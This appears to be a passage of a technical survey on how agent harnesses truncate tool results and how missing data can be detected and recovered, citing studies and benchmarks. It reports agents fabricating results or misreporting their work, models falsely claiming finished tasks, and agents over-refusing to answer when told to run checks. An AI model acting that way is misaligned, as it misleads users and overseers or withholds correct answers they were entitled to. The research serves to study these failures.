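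A reviewer that works from the same text as the agent will often miss the same gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a judge model approved a clinical note that recorded an important examination finding and also approved two versions with the finding removed in different ways. A separate method, which checks the note against a list of facts, identified the finding as missing when it was completely gone. A monitor would similarly need information from outside the result, such as the number of rows in the file, to catch the missing invoices.

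### What this says about newer models

None of the three main studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Kaynar and colleagues used two Llama models from 2024, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kraishan used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Sethi and colleagues relied mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash and repeated part of the test with three other models, of which the smaller ones fabricated more often. Stronger models may fabricate less, so the exact percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied to them.

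The best evidence on newer models concerns wrong values rather than missing ones. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models partly completed e-commerce tasks in which one earlier tool result contained a plausible error. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 76.5% of the tasks when the value was correct and 40.3% when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 fell from 71.6% to 36.3%. The models noticed the error in 21–34% of cases.

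These rates are lower than the 58.8% in Kraishan's test, but the tests differ, so the lower rates don't show that the newer models are worse. Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the model tried to fix it, and by this standard the models noticed just 47–59% of explicit failures. The models also hadn't made the call themselves, because the wrong value was already in the history when they took over.

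Asking the models to consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it had a limited effect here too. All three models tested noticed more errors and requested the data again more often, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks and the other two made only modest gains in task completion.

A wrong value sometimes conflicts with its context. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a tool gives "blockchain" as the main interest of a user who mostly watches local football. The 50 correct invoices in a truncated list may contain no such conflict, so the truncation could be even harder for newer models to detect than a wrong value.

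Developers' own tests show progress on related problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model is less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. In one comparison of training tasks, 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's final reports contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. But an agent that adds up 50 invoices and reports their sum as the total would probably pass such a test, because it used real data and described its work as it understood it.

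A stronger model can't read rows that were never returned to it, but it may be more likely to check whether any are missing, for instance by counting the rows in the file before adding up their values. None of these studies measured how often current models do this without being told to.

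## How incompleteness can be detected

An agent that receives the first 50 of 120 invoices can't tell from those rows that 70 are missing. The agent or its harness needs other evidence. The table lists four kinds, roughly from most to least reliable. For each, it gives one partial result that the evidence can reveal and one that it misses.

| Evidence | Reveals | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A total, length or cursor from the source | 50 rows with a stated total of 120 | 50 rows with a total that the service counted after the cut |
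| The form of the result | A JSON list with no closing bracket | A cut between two rows |
| Agreement between queries | Paid and unpaid invoices that don't add up to all invoices | A service that always reads only the first 50 rows |
| A model's judgement | A list that jumps from invoice 20 to invoice 31 | A tidy list that stops at invoice 50 |

The order isn't strict. A contradiction between two queries, for example, can be stronger evidence than an odd last line.

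### Totals, lengths and cursors

The simplest check is to compare what arrived with the total reported by the source. If the billing service returns 50 invoices along with `"total": 120`, the harness can calculate that 70 are missing.

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages and most API responses, has a check of this kind for each message. *RFC 9112*, the IETF standard for HTTP/1.1, describes two ways to mark where a message ends. The sender can give the body's length in bytes in a `Content-Length` field, or it can send the body in chunks and finish with a chunk of size zero. If fewer bytes arrive than the field specifies, or the final chunk never arrives, the client must record the message as incomplete. So if the connection drops after 1,000 bytes of a 2,300-byte invoice file, the harness can detect the loss even if the text stops at the end of a row.

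Some responses have neither marker and end when the connection closes. The client treats such a response as complete if the headers arrived intact and the connection reported no error. Encrypted connections offer some protection, because the server should send a closing alert, and a response without one counts as incomplete. On an unencrypted connection, a server could fail after row 50 and the response could still count as complete under the standard.

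These rules concern the delivery of a message, not whether the message holds all the data. If a service sends 100 of its 120 invoices and every byte arrives, the message is complete. HTTP does have a status code, 206, for responses that deliberately contain part of a file. *2××*, a reference page on HTTP's success codes, gives an example with these two fields:

```
Content-Range: bytes 21010-47021/47022
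Content-Length: 26012
```

A client that receives all 26,012 bytes specified by `Content-Length` has a complete message. But the `Content-Range` field shows that these bytes are the end of a 47,022-byte image, and that the first 21,010 bytes are not in the response. A harness that checks only `Content-Length` would not detect that the image is incomplete.

A length check can also raise false alarms. Benjamin (2021), a Chrome engineer, wrote on the HTTP working group's mailing list that Chrome reports an error when bytes or the final chunk are missing, but needs a workaround for faulty servers that report a page's uncompressed length when they send it compressed. The compressed page is usually shorter, so a complete page looks truncated.

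Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The protocol's *Pagination* (2026) lets a server split a long list into pages. Each page that has another after it includes a `nextCursor` token, which the client sends back to get the next page. A page without the token is the last. A short page doesn't show that the list has ended, because the server chooses the page size.

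The July 2026 rules also include a warning that an empty string is a valid cursor. Several programming languages treat an empty string as false, so a harness that tests `if cursor:` would stop at an empty cursor and treat a partial list as complete. The Model Context Protocol's earlier *Pagination* (2025) does not include this warning.

These rules cover only the lists of tools, prompts, resources and resource templates that a server offers, not what a tool returns. In the Model Context Protocol's schema, a tool result can contain text, structured data and an error flag, but it has no standard field for a total, a cursor or truncation. The schema does have such fields for autocomplete suggestions, where a response can contain three suggestions, a total of ten and `hasMore: true`. A billing tool can include a total in its structured data, but a harness can't use it without knowing the field's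 name.

Every result under the 2026 version must also include a `resultType` field, which is usually `"complete"`. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), this value means that the request succeeded and the result contains the final content. The other standard value, `"input_required"`, means that the server needs more information to finish. If an older server omits the field, the client must assume `"complete"`. The field describes the state of the request, so a harness shouldn't use it as evidence that a list is whole. One example in the schema shows a list of tools with both `resultType: "complete"` and a `nextCursor`.

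A harness that truncates a result can report exactly how much it removed. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* describes a library that adds a header, such as "Truncated: 20000 chars -> 2000 chars", to each result it truncates as text. The stop reason provides similar evidence for a response from another agent. Neither the header nor the stop reason shows whether data was lost at an earlier stage.

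The reported total can also be wrong. If the billing service applies its limit of 50 before counting, it returns 50 invoices with `"total": 50`, and comparing the two numbers doesn't reveal that any invoices are missing. Dip and colleagues included this kind of fault in their test services, modeled on APIs that report the size of a page as the total.

### Broken formats

A harness can check the form of a result without any information about the source. Every open bracket in a JSON document must be closed, so a cut at a fixed number of characters usually leaves text that a parser rejects. In a table, the last row may have too few fields. If a cut leaves `051,2026-04-1` at the end of the invoice list, the row has no amount and the date is missing a digit.

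A check for damaged data can miss a truncated result. A limit of 50 whole rows leaves every row intact. Even a cut in the middle of a number can leave a plausible row, as when an invoice for $1,350 becomes `051,2026-04-18,13`, which has three fields and a valid date. The only sign of the cut is the missing line break at the end, and many complete files lack one too.

Some harnesses remove this evidence on purpose. When a JSON result is too long, ToolRegistry deletes items from inside it so that the remaining text still parses. Its documentation gives this example:

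```
{"items":[{"value":0},{"value":1}],"_truncation":{"omitted_items":198,"omitted_chars":2970}}
```

The shortened document is still valid JSON, so it would pass a format check, but the added field shows that 198 items are missing. This is better for the model than broken JSON, provided the harness includes the count. If the shortened document and its count don't fit within the limit, ToolRegistry cuts the result as plain text instead.

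Odd formatting can also appear when the tool has returned everything in the source file. The file may be damaged, or it may be a log that a program is still writing. The agents that mistook a mixture of Markdown and HTML for a failed download overlooked the possibility that the source looked that way.

### A count that equals a limit

A list of exactly 50 rows is suspicious if the tool returns at most 50. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, shows how suspicious. Suppose that 30% of searches have more than 50 matches, 1% have exactly 50 and the other 69% have fewer. In 1,000 searches, the tool would return:

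- 300 lists of 50 rows that it had cut;
- 10 lists of 50 rows that were complete;
- 690 shorter lists, all complete.

Of the 310 lists with exactly 50 rows, 300 are partial. In symbols, with *T* as the true number of matches:

*P*(cut | 50 rows) = *P*(*T* > 50) / (*P*(*T* > 50) + *P*(*T* = 50)) = 0.30 / 0.31 ≈ 97%

Before the agent saw the list, the probability of a cut was 30%. A list exactly as long as the limit is strong evidence of a cut because a true count rarely equals the limit. The evidence would be weaker if the company filed its invoices in batches of 50, so that 20% of true counts were exactly 50. The probability of a cut would then be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%.

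The harness may not know whether the tool has a limit. Suppose it puts the chance of a 50-row limit at only 10%, and assumes that the tool otherwise returns everything. With the original figures, the calculation becomes:

*P*(cut | 50 rows) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.31 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.030 / 0.040 = 75%

A result count that is exactly a round number is worth checking, even when the documentation mentions no limit. Similarly, a text result of exactly 30,000 characters is probably truncated, because the lengths of long results are spread over thousands of values and a complete result would rarely have exactly that length.

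This check misses a cut if a later step changes the number of results. In the earlier example of one request passing through four programs, the service returned 100 of its 120 invoices, and the wrapper then dropped the eight unpaid ones. The harness would receive 92 invoices, which doesn't match any limit. The check has to run on the service's reply before the wrapper changes it.

### Comparing the answers to several queries

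If a service gives a wrong total, other queries to the same service may contradict it. Dip and colleagues test counts with a rule that any correct service should satisfy. For two conditions *A* and *B*, with *N* as the number of matching records:

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

The rule holds because every record that meets *A* either meets *B* or doesn't, and no record does both. For instance, the number of paid invoices plus the number of unpaid invoices must equal the total number of invoices. The harness doesn't need any of the three counts in advance.

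Suppose a larger company has issued 400 invoices this year, of which 260 are paid and 140 unpaid, and a fault in the service caps every total at 100.

| Query | True count | Service's answer |
|---|---|---|
| This year and paid | 260 | 100 |
| This year and not paid | 140 | 100 |
| This year | 400 | 100 |

The true counts satisfy the rule, since 260 + 140 = 400, but the counts the service returns break it, since 100 + 100 is not 100. When the true total is above the cap, the returned counts break the rule whenever both groups contain at least one invoice. If all 400 invoices were paid, the service would return 100, 0 and 100, and the check would miss the truncation. The harness should therefore choose a condition likely to split the records into two non-empty groups.

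Suppose the original company's service has loaded only the first 50 of its 120 invoices, 30 from March and 20 from April. It returns 30 for March, 20 for the other months and 50 in total. The rule holds, because 30 + 20 = 50, although the true counts are 30, 90 and 120.

The count identity can't detect rows that were never loaded, because it holds for any fixed set of records, including an incomplete one. A service that always reads the same half of a table will give wrong counts that agree with each other. The identity is good at finding a limit on the reported number, but to find missing rows, the harness needs a figure that doesn't come from the same loaded data, such as the number of lines in the original file.

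Dip and colleagues' harness applies the rule to each condition in a query, using two extra queries per condition. In their test catalog, the check could detect capped totals, ignored filters and off-by-one counts. It could not detect a filter that matched only the beginning of a value, or a service whose false answers were all consistent with one another.

The check can also raise an alarm when the count is right. If the service ignores the word "not", the harness's extra queries return wrong numbers even though the agent's own query may have worked. The researchers later added two faults, one imitating a timeout in part of a database and the other a cursor that skips tied records. The check raised an alarm on all 72 tasks with these faults, but the service had reported the correct count in 43 of them.

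Blank fields can make the counts disagree even when the service works properly. Suppose 70 invoices are due before July, 40 are due later and 10 have no due date. Many databases leave blanks out of both "due before July" and "not due before July", so the two counts add up to 110 instead of 120. A third query for blank dates would fix this, but Dip and colleagues' check doesn't include one. A new invoice that arrives between two queries can also cause a mismatch.

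The false alarm rate looks low in practice. When the researchers replayed the queries behind 49 correct answers from real APIs, the check raised no false alarms, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

However, the check would have caught only eight of the 60 wrong answers in the same test. In 14 cases, the agent had dropped one of the user's conditions, so the query had nothing left to split. In the other 38, the agent had written a different query from the one it needed, and the service's results for that query were consistent, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake.

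Many tools don't support such queries. Dip and colleagues judged that 25 of the 84 operations documented by 13 public APIs allowed the count identity. For 47, a harness could check whether each returned record met the filter, which finds wrongly included records but not missing ones.

### Checking a list that arrives in pages

When an agent collects a list page by page, the harness can check that no record appears twice, that pages don't overlap and that the number of records equals the stated total. These checks need no extra queries.

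Checks for missing records are less reliable when the data changes during the download. Many services use offset pagination, where the client asks for rows 1 to 50, then 51 to 100. JSON:API's *Cursor Pagination Profile* explains that if someone deletes a record from an earlier page, every later record moves up one place and the client skips one. If someone adds a record to an earlier page, the client may receive a record twice.

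Suppose the billing service lists its 120 invoices newest first, and the change happens just after the agent receives the first page.

| Change | Rows received | Different invoices | Total stated on the last page |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| The company adds an invoice | 121 | 120 | 121 |
| The company deletes the tenth invoice | 119 | 119 | 119 |

In the second row, the new invoice goes to the top of the list, so the old fiftieth invoice appears on both the first and second pages. The agent never receives the new invoice. A harness that only counts rows would get 121 and accept the list, but one that counts distinct invoice numbers would detect the mismatch.

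The deletion is harder to detect. The agent has 119 different invoices and the total is 119, but its list includes the deleted invoice and lacks the old fifty-first, which moved onto the page the agent had already read. The harness can detect the problem only by comparing this total with the 120 given on the first page. If the company also adds a backdated invoice at the end of the list, the total returns to 120 and this check passes too.

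Cursor pagination avoids many of these errors because the service continues from a particular record instead of a row number. For a long download from a database that changes often, the type of pagination may therefore be better evidence of completeness than a record count that matches the reported total.

### Can a model tell that something is missing?

If the source gives no total and the format looks normal, the harness can still ask a model whether a result seems complete. AbsenceBench, by Fu and colleagues, shows that models can have difficulty detecting missing text even when they can compare the shortened version with the original.

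The benchmark contains 4,302 tasks based on poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines precision *p* (the share of reported omissions that were real) and recall *r* (the share of real omissions that the model reported):

*F1* = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

A model that copied out the whole original would include every omission in its answer. But only about a tenth of each text was missing, so its precision would be about 0.1 and its F1 about 18% (2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1).

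| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mixtral did worse on average than a model that copied out everything.

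Added text was much easier to find than missing text. Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code at the same rate and asked three models to identify them. All three scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. Part of the difference may come from the choice of text, since lines about Harry Potter stand out more than ordinary ones.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suggest that a model can list a long run of missing lines in one go but has to keep restarting when the gaps are scattered. If so, a single cut at the end of a list should be one of the easier gaps to detect for a model that has the original. Extra reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% for the two models tested with and without it, and took about 8,000 more tokens per task.

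Current models can probably compare two texts better than these 2025 scores suggest, but that wouldn't help an agent that has only the shortened text.

Later work by Dip and colleagues is closer to an agent's situation, although it tested wrong counts rather than truncated lists. They asked a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, to decide whether a service's count was suspect. When the judge also received the results of the harness's consistency queries, it flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of runs without one. Without those results, it had no contradiction to interpret, and its verdicts did almost nothing to reduce wrong answers.

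### What false alarms cost

Because most results are good, a detector that raises an alarm for one good result in seven will produce many false alarms. The table applies the judge's two rates to 1,000 runs, first with a fault in 1% of them and then in 25%.

| Share of runs with a fault | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 138 | 6% |
| 25% | 206 | 104 | 66% |

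At the lower rate, about 17 of every 18 alarms are false. That rate may be close to the rate in ordinary coding work, where Kumar and Pandey found truncation markers in 0.92% of tool results. However, their figure is per tool result, while the judge's rates are per run.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent responds. Recounting the lines in a file takes only one short command, but if the agent refuses to answer, the user loses a correct answer. Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves. With this instruction, the models gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of runs when the service was faulty. But when the service worked, they answered correctly only 20.4% of the time, down from 92.1% without the instruction, apparently because they mostly refused to give a number.

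It therefore makes sense to run the precise checks that need little compute on every result, and to send only results that look doubtful to a model judge. If 30% of the results sent to the judge were faulty, about 72% of its alarms would be correct, assuming its error rates stayed the same. Checks learned from past results also raise false alarms, so they need similar care.

### What logs need to keep

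Nobody can tell afterwards whether a result was truncated if the log doesn't record its original size. The truncation test in *Harness or Model?* was inconclusive because the logs kept only 2,000-character previews. Results of 3,000 and 90,000 bytes would have left previews of the same length, although the lower truncation limit of 30,000 bytes would have cut only the larger one.

The cost data were also inconclusive. With the lower limit, the change in average cost per run could have been anything from a 19% fall to a 6% rise for Claude Opus 4.8, and from a 20% fall to a 53% rise for GPT-5.5. The two sets of runs also took place on different days and with different numbers of tasks running at once, so even a clear difference in cost might have had a cause other than the limit.

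*Harness or Model?* recommends logging the original length of every tool result and whether the limit took effect. That would be enough to analyze the harness's own cuts. To find earlier losses, the log also needs the request and whatever the source reported about its size. For the request that passed through four programs, a useful log might contain:

```
request             all invoices
service total       120 invoices
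service returned    100 invoices
wrapper passed on   92 invoices
command printed     50 invoices, 970 characters
harness limit       800 characters
model received      41 invoices, 799 characters
harness cut result  yes
```

An investigator who had only the last four lines would conclude that nine invoices were missing. The first four lines show the steps at which another 70 disappeared before the harness received the result.

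A harness can also keep the complete output. ToolRegistry can save the full text of each truncated result for 24 hours, along with its size and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. An investigator can recalculate the hash to check that the saved copy hasn't changed. This storage is off by default, and some companies won't want to keep copies of private data. A harness that discards the full text can still log its original length and whether it was truncated for every call, since these take up almost no space and reveal little about the content.

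## Requesting the missing data

An agent that has detected that it has only 50 of 120 invoices can often get the other 70. The table shows five ways to do this when the user wants the total of all the invoices.

| Method | What happens | Further calls by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Next page | The agent requests rows 51 to 100, then rows 101 to 120 | 2 |
| Ranged read | The agent reads the file again, starting at line 52 | 1 |
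| Narrower queries | The agent requests the invoices for each month separately | 4 |
| Saved output | The agent runs a short program that adds up the amounts in a saved copy of the full result | 1 |
| Automatic collection | The harness requests every page before it returns anything to the agent | 0 |

For a list this short, any of these methods would work. For longer lists, they differ widely in the resources they require, and agents seem to use some methods much more readily than others.

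### Pages and ranged reads

To get the next page of a list, the agent repeats its request with the page number or cursor that came with the previous page. A tool can help by also giving the total number of pages. In *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, every response includes the current page, the total number of pages, a flag for whether more text exists and the number of tokens left in the agent's budget. It also includes a hint, such as "Page 2/3; create() is on this page." An agent looking for that function can stop at page 2, and one that needs the whole text can get the rest with one more call.

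An agent can get the rest of a truncated file with a ranged read, which takes a starting line number instead of a cursor. In a coding session published on Traces, the file reader's notice included that number: "Showing lines 1-2000 of 2500. Use offset=2001 to continue."

The agent can't always work out that number. Suppose a file has 5,000 long lines, and a limit of 50 kilobytes stops the read at line 243. If the tool's description mentions only a limit of 2,000 lines, the agent might continue from line 2,001 and miss 1,757 lines. *AT-AT* (2026), a method that improves tool descriptions using records of earlier runs, filled a similar gap in the description of a file reader, which had given only the line limit. The revised description adds the limit of about 50 kilobytes and states that the response will include the last line shown and a suggested line to continue from.

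The new description also recommends one large read over many small ones. The main reason is that the harness resends the whole prompt after every call. Suppose the prompt already contains *C* tokens and the agent fetches *k* pages of *r* tokens, one per turn. Over those turns, the harness sends:

- *kr* tokens of new text;
- *kC* + *rk*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens that it has sent before, which the provider can read from its cache.

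Suppose a larger company has 12,000 invoices, which fill 240 pages of about 240 tokens each, and the prompt starts at 40,000 tokens. At the prices given earlier for Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 per million new tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens), the input costs are as follows.

| Method | New tokens | Cached tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 pages, one per turn | 57,600 | 16.5 million | $3.76 |
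| One read of the whole list | 57,600 | 40,000 | $0.47 |
| A program that returns only the total | About 10 | 40,000 | $0.01 |

These figures exclude the text the model writes to make each call, which would add most to the first row. Reading page by page would also take far more turns than usual. In Kumar and Pandey's sample of coding runs, the median was between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the model and harness, and runs with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much.

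Agents also fetch a lot of text they don't need. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyzed tool results from benchmark runs and counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it. On average, agents used 27% of the tokens they received, and used nothing from 36% of the results. This measure would underestimate use in a task like the invoice total, though, because the agent needs every amount but may mention only the sum.

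### Narrower queries

A narrower query returns fewer rows so that the result fits within the limit. If the user asks about Harlow, the agent can search for that name instead of reading the whole list. *AT-AT* added similar advice to the description of a search tool that returns at most 100 matches. If the tool cuts the list, the agent should search only certain folders or files, or use a more specific pattern.

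To get the total, the agent needs a set of narrower queries that together cover every invoice exactly once, since any single one would leave some out. With a limit of 50 rows, it could request one month at a time and receive 30 invoices for March, 35 for April, 28 for May and 27 for June. No month reaches the limit, and the four results add up to 120. If April had returned exactly 50 rows, the agent would need to split the month in two and query each half. An invoice with no date would appear in none of the four results, so a separate count of all the invoices is a useful check.

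Some services can calculate the total. A database can return the sum of a column as a single row, which transfers much less data than fetching the column and isn't affected by a limit on the number of rows returned. The sum is complete only if the service has all the invoices, but that is also true of the other methods.

### Do agents ask for the next page?

Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, looked for requests for further pages in the logs of a program that connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to seven online services. The program shortens long responses to fit a token limit. Some tools often produced long responses. For example, 28% of requests for the changes in a proposed code update produced responses of more than 8,000 tokens. The researchers found no case of an agent using a pagination cursor to request the second part of a response.

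The evidence comes from one program, and nobody has confirmed it elsewhere. Two other teams shared data from their own Claude Code sessions, but the researchers used it only to check other results. The paper doesn't report how many responses the program shortened, so the true rate of requests for the missing data could be low rather than zero. It also doesn't describe the notice that agents received. If the notice was unclear about how to continue, a better one might have changed the result.

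If agents read only the first part of a result, designers could try to put the most useful items there. Petrova and colleagues tested this on 500 bug reports from Python projects. For each report, a search listed up to 50 files, and the researchers checked where the file that needed fixing appeared. It came first in 24.2% of tasks when the files were in the search tool's usual order, and in 35.0% when they were sorted by how many words their paths shared with the bug report.

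The better order didn't lead to better answers when the researchers gave five models 100 of the tasks and asked which file contained the relevant code. Sorting raised the share of these tasks' lists with the right file at the top from 50% to between 70% and 72%. Accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +2.2 percentage points, and the change wasn't statistically significant for any model.

Petrova and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the first part includes the right file, but not where the file ranks within that part. Their test supports only the claim about rank. The right file was on the list in all 100 tasks, so they never measured what happens when it is missing. The prompt also told the models to ignore the order of the files, which may have reduced any effect of rank. Still, the claim about inclusion is plausible, since a model that never receives a file's name could only guess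 it or recall it from training.

### What agents do after a truncation notice

Agents seem to respond much more actively in Kumar and Pandey's data. The researchers classified the agent's next action after each of the 518 truncation notices among 56,164 tool results.

| Type of notice | Notices | Next action was a narrower query |
|---|---|---|
| With advice on how to get the rest | 468 | 76.9% |
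| Without advice | 50 | 44.0% |

When the truncation notice included advice, only one agent ended its run immediately. No agent repeated the same command, which would have produced the same truncated result.

The difference of 33 points suggests that advice helps, but it doesn't come from an experiment. The type of notice probably depended on the tool and harness, which could also affect what the agent does next. Only 50 notices came without advice, and if the notices are independent, the margin of error for the difference runs from about 19 to 47 points. The sample also excludes runs that reached their step limit, so it would miss an agent that kept rereading a long log until it ran out of steps.

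The same agents could produce both studies' results, because narrowing a query is different from requesting the next page. Suppose an agent receives a truncated list of bug reports and then searches for one report by name. Kumar and Pandey would count this as a narrower query, while Petrova and colleagues would find no request with a cursor.

Petrova and colleagues also write that agents go straight to their next reasoning or editing step after a truncated response. If those agents rarely narrowed their queries either, they behaved differently from the ones in Kumar and Pandey's sample. But Petrova and colleagues give no count of narrower queries, so it is unclear from the reported logs whether the two samples differ.

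The agents also worked in different conditions. Kumar and Pandey studied two open-weight models that mostly worked with files and shell commands, and typical advice was to search with `grep -n`. Petrova and colleagues' program returned lists from online services to commercial coding agents. A direct test would be to give the same agent a truncated list with both a cursor and a search filter, and record which one it uses.

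If an agent computing the invoice total narrows its search to unpaid invoices, it has responded to the notice but still lacks most of the missing amounts. Kumar and Pandey point out that their records don't show whether agents recovered the missing content correctly. Their 76.9% therefore measures how often agents reacted to a notice, and the share that got the data they needed could be much lower.

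### Automatic collection by the harness

If agents don't request further pages, the harness can do it for them. For a service that uses cursors, the steps are simple:

```
rows = empty list
cursor = none
repeat:
    page = request the list with this cursor
    add the page's rows to rows
    cursor = the page's next cursor
until the page has no next cursor
```

The agent makes one call and receives one result, so fetching the 240 pages in the earlier example no longer takes 240 turns. The harness also avoids mistakes an agent could make partway through a long list, such as skipping a page or stopping early.

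The loop needs a limit, because a faulty service could return the same cursor forever and a very large list could take hours to download. At half a second per request, 240 pages take two minutes. Some services also restrict the number of requests per minute. If the harness stops at its limit, the result is partial again and needs a notice giving the number of rows collected.

Automatic collection can also download pages the agent doesn't need. An agent that only needs to know whether any invoice is unpaid could stop at the first unpaid one, but the harness would download all 240 pages regardless of what the agent needs to know. One compromise is to return the first page with the total and offer the agent a separate tool that collects the rest in one call.

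Once the harness has all the rows, it still needs a way to give them to the model. The 12,000 invoices take up about 57,600 tokens, which would fit in a large context window but be expensive to keep there. Many harnesses would save a list of that size to a file.

### Searching saved output

When the full result is in a file, the agent can read a range of lines, search for a word or run a program on it. For totals and counts, a program is usually the best choice because it can process every row without adding the rows to the prompt.

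The notice has to suggest something the agent can do. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, the harness adapts its advice to the agent's tools. It advises an agent that can start subagents to have one search and read the file, and it advises a subagent that can't start others to go through the file in parts.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes three ways this can fail. The agent may never open the file, search for the wrong term, or read an extract that leaves out the decisive line. In each case the agent has only partial data, even though the harness has kept everything. The guide recommends that harnesses record which parts of a saved file the agent loaded, so that an investigator can tell these failures apart.

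### Agents that don't open the file

Zhang and colleagues, who worked with the geochemistry simulator, measured how often agents skip a saved report. They gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required running a simulation. In one condition, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the prompt, shortening it only if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received a table of contents with line numbers and had to open individual sections to read them.

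| Model | Runs in which the agent read no part of the saved report | Change in accuracy compared with pasting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | +0.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0% | −11.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | −7.9 points |

Agents that skipped the report usually read a second file instead, containing values they had chosen to save from the simulator. These files show more digits than the report. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and GPT-5.1's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only its own file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose the wrong option, 2.750.

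After correcting for testing five models, the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause of GPT-5.2's fall in the table. Agents' simulations also varied between runs, which made the comparison less precise. The researchers therefore took 131 of GPT-5.2's runs, stopped each one after its first successful simulation, and continued it under both conditions. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report pasted in and 61.8% with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5), so the delivery method very probably caused the loss.

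They then tried several changes to the instructions or the delivery.

| How the agent received the report | GPT-5.2 correct | GPT-5.1 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the prompt | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Saved, with a table of contents | 63.3% | 53.8% |
| Saved, with a reminder to round correctly | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Saved, with an instruction to answer from the report | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| Pasted if it was under 100,000 characters, otherwise saved | 67.9% | 61.8% |

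The instruction that worked named the report as the authoritative source and told the agent not to answer from its own files. With it, GPT-5.2 always read some of the report and returned to its original accuracy. GPT-5.1 improved by about eight points but stayed about five points below its score with pasted reports. GPT-5.4, which hadn't lost accuracy overall, also gained about eight points. The reminder to round didn't consistently help, so the main problem was which file the agents read.

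Much of the lost accuracy is specific to this test, where the wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit. In everyday use, 2.750 would often be close enough. But skipping the saved file could do more harm in other tasks. Most of the agents that skipped the report had another copy of the number they needed, whereas an agent with a preview of 50 invoices can't find the missing 70 anywhere else.

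The result suggests adding a line to the truncation notice, such as "The full list is in `invoices.csv`. Use that file for totals." None of these studies tested that wording on truncated lists. The GPT models also ran without a specified level of reasoning, so they might skip fewer reports if they reasoned more.

### Search results delivered as files

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two ways of delivering search results, either directly to the agent or in a file that the agent had to read. It tested ten combinations of five models and four harnesses on 116 questions about long conversation histories, using both a word search and a search by meaning.

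| Search | Average accuracy, results in the prompt | Average accuracy, results in a file | Combinations that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| By words | 83.8% | 72.5% | 9 of 10 |
| By meaning | 72.5% | 72.4% | 5 of 10 |

The effect varied widely between harnesses, which the averages don't show. With the word search, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 55.2% in OpenAI's Codex, but only from 89.7% to 87.1% in the researchers' own harness. With the search by meaning, files improved accuracy in five combinations and reduced it in the rest. The loss in nine of ten combinations that Zhang and colleagues cite from this study applies only to the word search.

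Sen and colleagues suggest that a saved file turns one step into several, because the agent has to find the file, open it and work the contents into its answer. They didn't trace where individual answers went wrong, so this remains a guess.

The study's figures also vary a lot between experiments. The second experiment appears to repeat a condition from the first, with the word search, the full conversation history and results in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 55.2% and 81.9%. These gaps are as large as many of the losses from using files, so the study is reasonable evidence that using files can lower scores but poor evidence of how much.

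### When reading from files works well

Other results are far more favorable. In *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol answered seven sets of questions about long texts. The baseline put the full text in the prompt. In the other condition, the agent read parts of the text from files with shell commands. Compared with the baseline, accuracy with files ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40.0 points higher for Opus 4.5, and from 1.0 to 30.9 points higher for GPT 5.6 Sol.

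Some of the texts were longer than Opus 4.5's context window of 200,000 tokens, which probably explains part of the largest gains. But even the worst result nearly matched the baseline. One of the seven sets scatters 32 marked numbers through a long text and asks for all of them. This task resembles the invoice total more than a question about a single fact does. A good search can find every marked number without the agent reading the text in between.

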